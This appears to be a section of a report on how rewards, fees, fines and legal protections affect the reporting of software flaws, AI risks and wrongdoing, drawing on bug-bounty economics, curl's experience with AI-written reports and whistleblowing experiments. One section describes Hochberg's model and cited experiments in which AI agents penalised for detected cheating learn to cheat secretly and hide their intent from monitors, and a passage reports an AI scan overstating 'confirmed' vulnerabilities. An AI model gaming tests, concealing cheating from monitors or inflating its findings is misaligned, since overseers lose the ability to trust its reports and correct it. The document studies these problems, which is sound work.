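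| Reward | Effort | Threshold with no charge | Threshold with a $500 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | 2% | 6.7% |
| $10,000 | $2 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| $250 | $200 | 80% | 93% |
| $250 | $2 | 0.8% | 67% |

The $2 rows represent someone who has an AI model find the flaw and write the report. At $250, the minimum payment in OpenAI's safety programme, a person who puts in $200 of work must be 80% sure of being paid to break even. A person who puts in $2 of work needs less than a 1% chance, so they can send in nearly anything. A low reward therefore discourages careful people more than careless ones.

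A $500 charge would also deter some honest people. Take a student with $1,000 in savings who values money by its square root, the model of risk aversion used earlier. Without the charge, the student reports any suspicion that is at least 4.4% likely to be right. With the charge, that threshold rises to 16.5%, because a refuted report would leave the student only $300. The charge would also hurt people who find rare failures. If an attack works 1% of the time and the checker tries it seven times, the checker has a 6.8% chance of seeing it work, so even a red-teamer who is certain that the flaw is real would barely break even.

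A much smaller charge is enough to stop mass-produced fakes. If a fake costs $2 to generate and has a one in a thousand chance of fooling the checker, it makes an average profit of $8. A $10 charge turns that into an average loss of about $2 but raises the careful red-teamer's threshold only from 2% to 2.1%.

The threshold for reporting a suspected flaw should depend on how much damage the flaw could do. If checking a report costs $500 and knowing about a routine flaw is worth $25,000, the developer should want to hear about suspicions that are at least 2% likely to be right. For a flaw that could cause $10 million of damage, the threshold falls to 0.005%. A charge for filing a report that makes sense for ordinary software bugs could therefore deter people from reporting the most damaging flaws.

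Employees already face something like a penalty for refuted warnings, which can damage their reputation. If that damage is equivalent to losing $20,000 and the credit for a confirmed warning is equivalent to gaining $10,000, an engineer has to be 67% sure that a warning will be confirmed before speaking up. An employer that added a fine for refuted warnings would raise that threshold, and staff would reasonably see the fine as retaliation.

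### Fines for staying silent

Penalties can also cause over-reporting. Banks must report transactions that they suspect of money laundering, and regulators can fine them for failing to report a real case. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models what happens when these fines are too high. In his model, banks protect themselves by also reporting less suspicious transactions, so investigators, who use the reports to choose their targets, learn less from each report.

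A fine for silence has the same effect as a reward for reporting, so the expected fine F is added to R and L in the denominator of the reporting formula. If reporting takes $200 worth of effort, the expected fine for ignoring a real case is $100,000, and there is no reward or charge, the threshold is 200/100,000 = 0.2%.

Takáts also argues that more reports can mean less information. Suppose investigators can check 100 reports a month. If banks send 100 reports, 20 of them real, investigators find all 20. If banks send 1,000, 40 of them real, and investigators can't tell which are most serious, they find four on average. An International Monetary Fund summary of *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* lists lower fines and a fee for each report among the remedies. In the example with the $100,000 fine, a fee of $1,800 would bring the threshold back up to 2%.

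It is hard to tell from the number of reports whether this has happened. Gao (2022) cites official figures showing that US banks filed about 840,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2014 and over 1.1 million in 2019. Banks might have noticed more crime or become more defensive. Takáts finds the evidence consistent with excessive reporting, but a study of Italian banks suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to estimate the effect of inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports.

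The two results are compatible. An inspector can look at how a bank searches for suspicious transactions and push it to search better, but a fine for missing one mainly gives the bank a reason to report whatever it has already noticed.

AI developers and their staff could respond as Takáts predicts. If a state fines developers for omitting incidents but never for reporting trivial ones, it should expect many trivial reports. Likewise, a company that blames its red team only for missed dangers will receive longer lists of possible dangers that make it harder to tell which are serious. The company could ask for a probability with each item, so that managers can check the most likely and most harmful first. A handful of developers won't file as many incident reports as banks file reports, but systems that monitor millions of AI agents might produce that many alerts.

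### The end of curl's bug bounty

The best-documented case of mass false reporting involves curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. During 2025 and early 2026, its small security team received a growing number of AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws. According to the technology news site LWN, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, tried banning the senders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public worked only to some degree. The project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

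On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending the bounty "may not make much difference." The project had also moved its reporting to the code-hosting site GitHub, which he soon considered a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he announced that the project would return to the bounty platform HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

By April the false reports were no longer a problem. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the senders had used AI. In a later post, *The pressure*, he put the rate at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one report a day.

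This is weak evidence that the bounty caused the junk reports, because the payments stopped, the platform changed twice and AI models improved, all within a few months. Developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better models explain much of it. The case shows that a project can receive many valid reports without paying for them, at least when AI has made them easy to produce and the software is famous.

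Good reports still take time to check. At a 15–16% confirmation rate, the team has to read six or seven reports to find one real vulnerability. Stenberg's family and friends had begun to worry about his working hours. The team also can't rely on how confident a report sounds. In May it received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team accepted one, of low severity.

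AI developers that run bounties will have the same problem, but they can pay more people to check reports. They can also require a working demonstration, which lets them test the claim automatically before anyone reads it. In another post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg notes that AI tools now often produce a demonstration after a prompt or two, so providing one no longer takes a red-teamer much effort.

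### When penalties encourage concealment

Penalizing mistakes can also reduce the number of true reports. *Fixed or just hidden* (Hochberg, November 2026) models what happens when a developer trains an AI system by reinforcement learning and penalizes cheating that a monitor detects. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more frequent if it earns a reward.

The model's tasks include some that nobody can solve honestly. On each one, an AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that the monitor is less likely to detect, or report that the task can't be solved. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and the penalty withholds that reward from detected cheating. Suppose that the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, that cheating costs the agent 0.02, and that hiding it costs another 0.05. On an unsolvable task, the average payoffs are

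open cheating: 1 − 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.08

hidden cheating: 1 − 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.63

giving up: 0

Training will therefore replace open cheating with hidden cheating. Even if the agent cheats as often as before, the monitor will flag only 30% of these tasks instead of 90%, and the developer may think the penalty has worked. To make hidden cheating unprofitable, the monitor would have to catch more than 93% of it. Alternatively, the developer could add a fine on top of the lost reward, but the fine would have to be at least 2.1 times the reward. A smaller fine would only make hidden cheating more attractive relative to open cheating.

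The penalty works better on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. If honest work on a solvable task lowers the agent's payoff by 0.30, the expected payoff from honest work is 0.70 times the chance that the task is solvable. This exceeds 0.63 as long as the agent puts that chance above 90%.

Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for reporting that a task can't be solved. The developer checks a random share of these reports and gives no reward for false ones. If a report can earn as large a reward as a solution, the best share to check in this example is about 41%.

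| Share of reports checked | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|
| 20% | Report every task as unsolvable |
| 41% | Work honestly if the chance that the task is unsolvable is below 10%; otherwise report it |
| 100% | Work honestly below 10%, cheat secretly between 10% and 63%, report above 63% |

If the developer checks too few reports, the agent can collect the reward without working, but if it checks too many, reporting a task that might be solvable becomes so risky that the agent gains more from hidden cheating. The developer can't calculate the right share of reports to check from its monitor's results, because that share depends on how much cheating the monitor misses. It can avoid the problem by repairing the test so that cheating earns nothing, at least for the flaws it knows about.

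When Hochberg simulated the training of a single neural network, the rewards for reporting didn't always work. If the developer introduced them together with the penalty, reports failed to replace hidden cheating in about half of the runs under one training method and in all of them under another. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this failure in nearly all runs.

Experiments with real AI models give mixed support. In one that Hochberg cites, researchers penalized a model whenever a second model caught it cheating, and after prolonged training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. He also reanalysed 266 training runs in which coding models could pass a visible test without solving the whole problem. Stronger penalties went with fewer large gaps between visible and full test results, which appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of 90 with the strongest one.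 Hochberg acknowledges that his conditions for concealment have not been tested in the training of large language models.

Hochberg's model is about AI systems in training, and only part of it, including the comparison of payoffs, applies to employees. An engineer who will get into trouble for an incomplete safety test has a reason to hide the gap if hiding it is easy. An impossible deadline resembles an unsolvable task, since a team with three days for a three-week test can either pretend to have finished or admit that it hasn't. A developer could give full credit for an honest "we could not complete this", much as aviation grants immunity to pilots who promptly report honest mistakes. It could also check a sample of those statements.

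The predicted outcome carries over less well to employees. Training runs an AI model through a huge number of attempts and reinforces whatever gets the most reward. Employees choose whether to falsify a test far less often, and many would refuse even if they could get away with it. They also learn from what happens to others, so one harsh punishment could lead a whole team to keep quiet. The 41% figure is based on invented costs and shouldn't guide any company's audits.

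Hochberg detects concealment by comparing the monitor used in training with a second one that has no effect on the agent's rewards. A company can similarly compare the incidents that teams report with those that outsiders find in a random sample of logs. If the teams' count falls after the company introduces a penalty but the outsiders' count doesn't, the teams have probably started hiding incidents. The comparison fails if the teams and the outsiders miss the same incidents.

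### Whether money drives out conscience

Many people care about more than money, but the formula for when to report leaves this out. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey answers from more than 42,000 US government employees. Moral concerns were a better predictor of whether people reported wrongdoing than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with the recognition and rewards they received at work. The findings are correlational and mostly concern ordinary misconduct, but they are consistent with the many AI employees who have spoken up even though doing so hurt them.

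Psychologists use the term *crowding out* for cases where payment weakens a moral motive. A person who would have reported a danger because it was right may begin to treat the decision as a financial one, and find that reporting doesn't pay. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested this in survey experiments with a representative panel of over 2,000 employees, comparing monetary rewards, protection, a duty to report, and liability for not reporting. In some cases, offering a reward reduced reporting.

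Eligibility limits may have a similar effect. Many reward programmes pay only for large cases. The US tax authority's, for example, requires at least $2 million to be in dispute. ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) discusses an experiment on the effect of such limits, which Berger, Perreault and Wainberg ran with 166 graduate accounting students. In a summary from Florida Atlantic University, one of the researchers says that if the risks of reporting seem greater than the potential reward, people are much less likely to report a fraud than if they had never heard of the programme. An AI employee who learns that a whistleblower award covers only lawbreaking might likewise conclude that a lawful danger isn't worth reporting.

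Experiments with real money have been more favourable to rewards. In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found in a laboratory that rewards, fines for staying silent and even simple commands all made people more likely to report misconduct. The last result matters for AI developers because a company could tell its testers that they must report any sign of a severe risk without paying them extra, although participants in the laboratory, unlike employees, did not risk dismissal for obeying.

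Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied how money interacts with the wish for public approval. According to Butler and colleagues' 2017 working paper, 324 students in California took part. Some formed companies of one manager and two employees, and six people in each session played the public. A manager could break the law, which doubled the earnings shared within the company but cost each member of the public money. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did so. Reporting cost the equivalent of $2.50, and in half of the experiment's versions it also earned a $5 reward. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about its losses and whether it could send whistleblowers smiling or frowning faces.

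| Public's situation | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its losses, can't respond | 21% | 61% |
| Unaware of its losses, can respond | 6% | 31% |
| Aware of its losses, can't respond | 25% | 19% |
| Aware of its losses, can respond | 22% | 55% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. In the fourth, reporting fell slightly, but this could easily have been chance, since each group had only 14 to 28 employees. Public judgement didn't weaken the effect of the reward, and whistleblowers who received money got more public approval.

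When people didn't know they had been harmed, the possibility of frowning faces discouraged reporting. Such unawareness may be more common with AI risks, because the public can't see a danger inside a company and may never know that a warning averted it. A reward combined with anonymity would suit these cases best. A well-publicized incident that has already hurt people is closer to the case in the last row.

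The size of the reward may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Butler and colleagues paid employees twice what it cost them to report, so those who reported gained money. In the experiment with accounting students, the reward programme did harm when the reward seemed too small to cover the risks. The method matters too, since Feldman and Lobel's participants answered survey questions, while the laboratory participants had real money at stake, though only a few dollars.

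Small rewards are therefore the riskiest to offer AI staff. The red-team lead in the earlier example would give up $250,000 for a clear conscience, but expected a warning to cost $350,000. Suppose a $5,000 reward makes the lead think of the warning in financial terms, so that a clear conscience is worth only $200,000. Even counting the reward, the lead's net loss from warning grows from $100,000 to $145,000. A $200,000 reward would more than cover the loss, even if it also reduced the value of a clear conscience to $200,000.

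Companies also worry that outside awards will draw reports away from their internal channels. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* surveyed people about hypothetical cases and measured how much they cared about others. It found that those who cared more responded to rewards for reporting to the authorities but remained willing to report inside the company. This is encouraging for AI developers, which can usually fix a dangerous model faster than an authority can investigate it.

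### False claims under whistleblower protection

In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, employees could report only managers who had broken the law, so it couldn't test whether incentives produce false accusations. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, let employees report falsely and found that protection from dismissal can encourage false reports even without a payment.

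An experiment in Hamburg involved 600 people, nearly all students. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could break a rule for profit, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to pay for an investigation. The misconduct harmed a fourth person, who made no decisions. Employers earned more by replacing unproductive employees, and they dismissed nearly all of these employees when there was no whistleblower protection. They also dismissed 30% of productive employees who had reported them, but only 1% of those who had not.

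The researchers then compared three protection rules with a baseline of no protection. The first rule protected anyone who sent a report. The second protected the sender only if the prosecutor investigated, and the third only if the investigation confirmed the misconduct.

| | No protection | Any report | Investigated report | Confirmed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
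| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who made false reports | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| Productive employees who made false reports | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

The percentages for employees are the shares who would report in each situation. Under the most generous rule, most unproductive employees accused innocent employers to save their jobs. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports, and misconduct was no less common than without protection. When protection required confirmation, false reports fell sharply while true ones remained common. Prosecutors also made fewer mistakes, either missing misconduct or investigating an innocent employer in 23% of cases, compared with 41% under the most generous rule.

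Protecting only confirmed reports would work poorly for AI risks. The employees in the experiment knew whether their employer had broken the rule, and investigations always uncovered the truth. An engineer may only suspect that a colleague falsified a test. If the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the suspicion is right, there is an 80% chance that the report won't be protected. With a 20% risk of dismissal and $1.5 million in unvested shares, the protection lowers the expected loss from reporting only from $300,000 to $240,000. In another version of the experiment, investigations missed 30% of the misconduct, and true reports did not fall significantly. But those employees still knew that their accusations were true, and the engineer would not.

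The experiment also made false claims unusually tempting, because unproductive employees were almost certain to lose their jobs and faced no penalty for lying. It is hard to tell how common false claims are outside the laboratory. Mechtenberg and colleagues report that requests to the US agency that handles many whistleblower retaliation cases rose from 1,842 in 2006 to 3,335 in 2016. The agency dismissed half of the cases it completed in 2016, and complainants withdrew another 21%. Some of those complainants may have made false claims, but others may have told the truth and lacked proof.

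A compromise is to protect reports based on a reasonable belief while letting the employer rely on performance records from before the report. An engineer with a genuine suspicion would be protected even if it turned out to be wrong. A person whose manager had already documented months of poor work would gain little from a last-minute accusation. The compromise depends on honest records, but a company that expects a report could start building a case against the employee early.

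### Larger awards and the quality of tips

Critics of whistleblower awards argue that large payments attract speculative accusations, and the reporting formula partly supports this. If a tip costs $20,000 in lawyers' fees and lost time, a $1 million award makes it worthwhile at a 2% chance of success, and a $10 million award at 0.2%. But the larger award also draws tips from people who have strong evidence and a lot to lose. The average tip may therefore get worse even as the authorities learn about more real violations.

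No published study seems to compare tip quality at different award sizes. Butler and colleagues cite a series of law-journal articles in which Engstrom found that the data on the False Claims Act did not justify several common worries about distortion. They also describe later evidence on the SEC's programme as fairly positive. Neither body of work settles whether raising an award from, say, $1 million to $10 million lowers the quality of tips.

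The number of tips is a poor measure of whether rewards and penalties distort reporting. Two people can send more than half of the SEC's tips in a year, so a sudden increase may come from one persistent sender rather than a general response to large awards. The few people who receive awards aren't a useful measure either, because cases take years and many valid tips lead to sanctions too small to qualify for an award.

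A public authority that offered awards for tips about AI violations could collect better evidence from the start by recording what share of tips investigators considered worth pursuing and what share they confirmed. It could then compare those shares before and after a change in the award. Tips about AI might be harder to sort than tips about fraud, since an investigator may need weeks of testing to assess a claim about a model's behaviour. If checking takes that long, even a modest number of weak tips could delay work on urgent ones.
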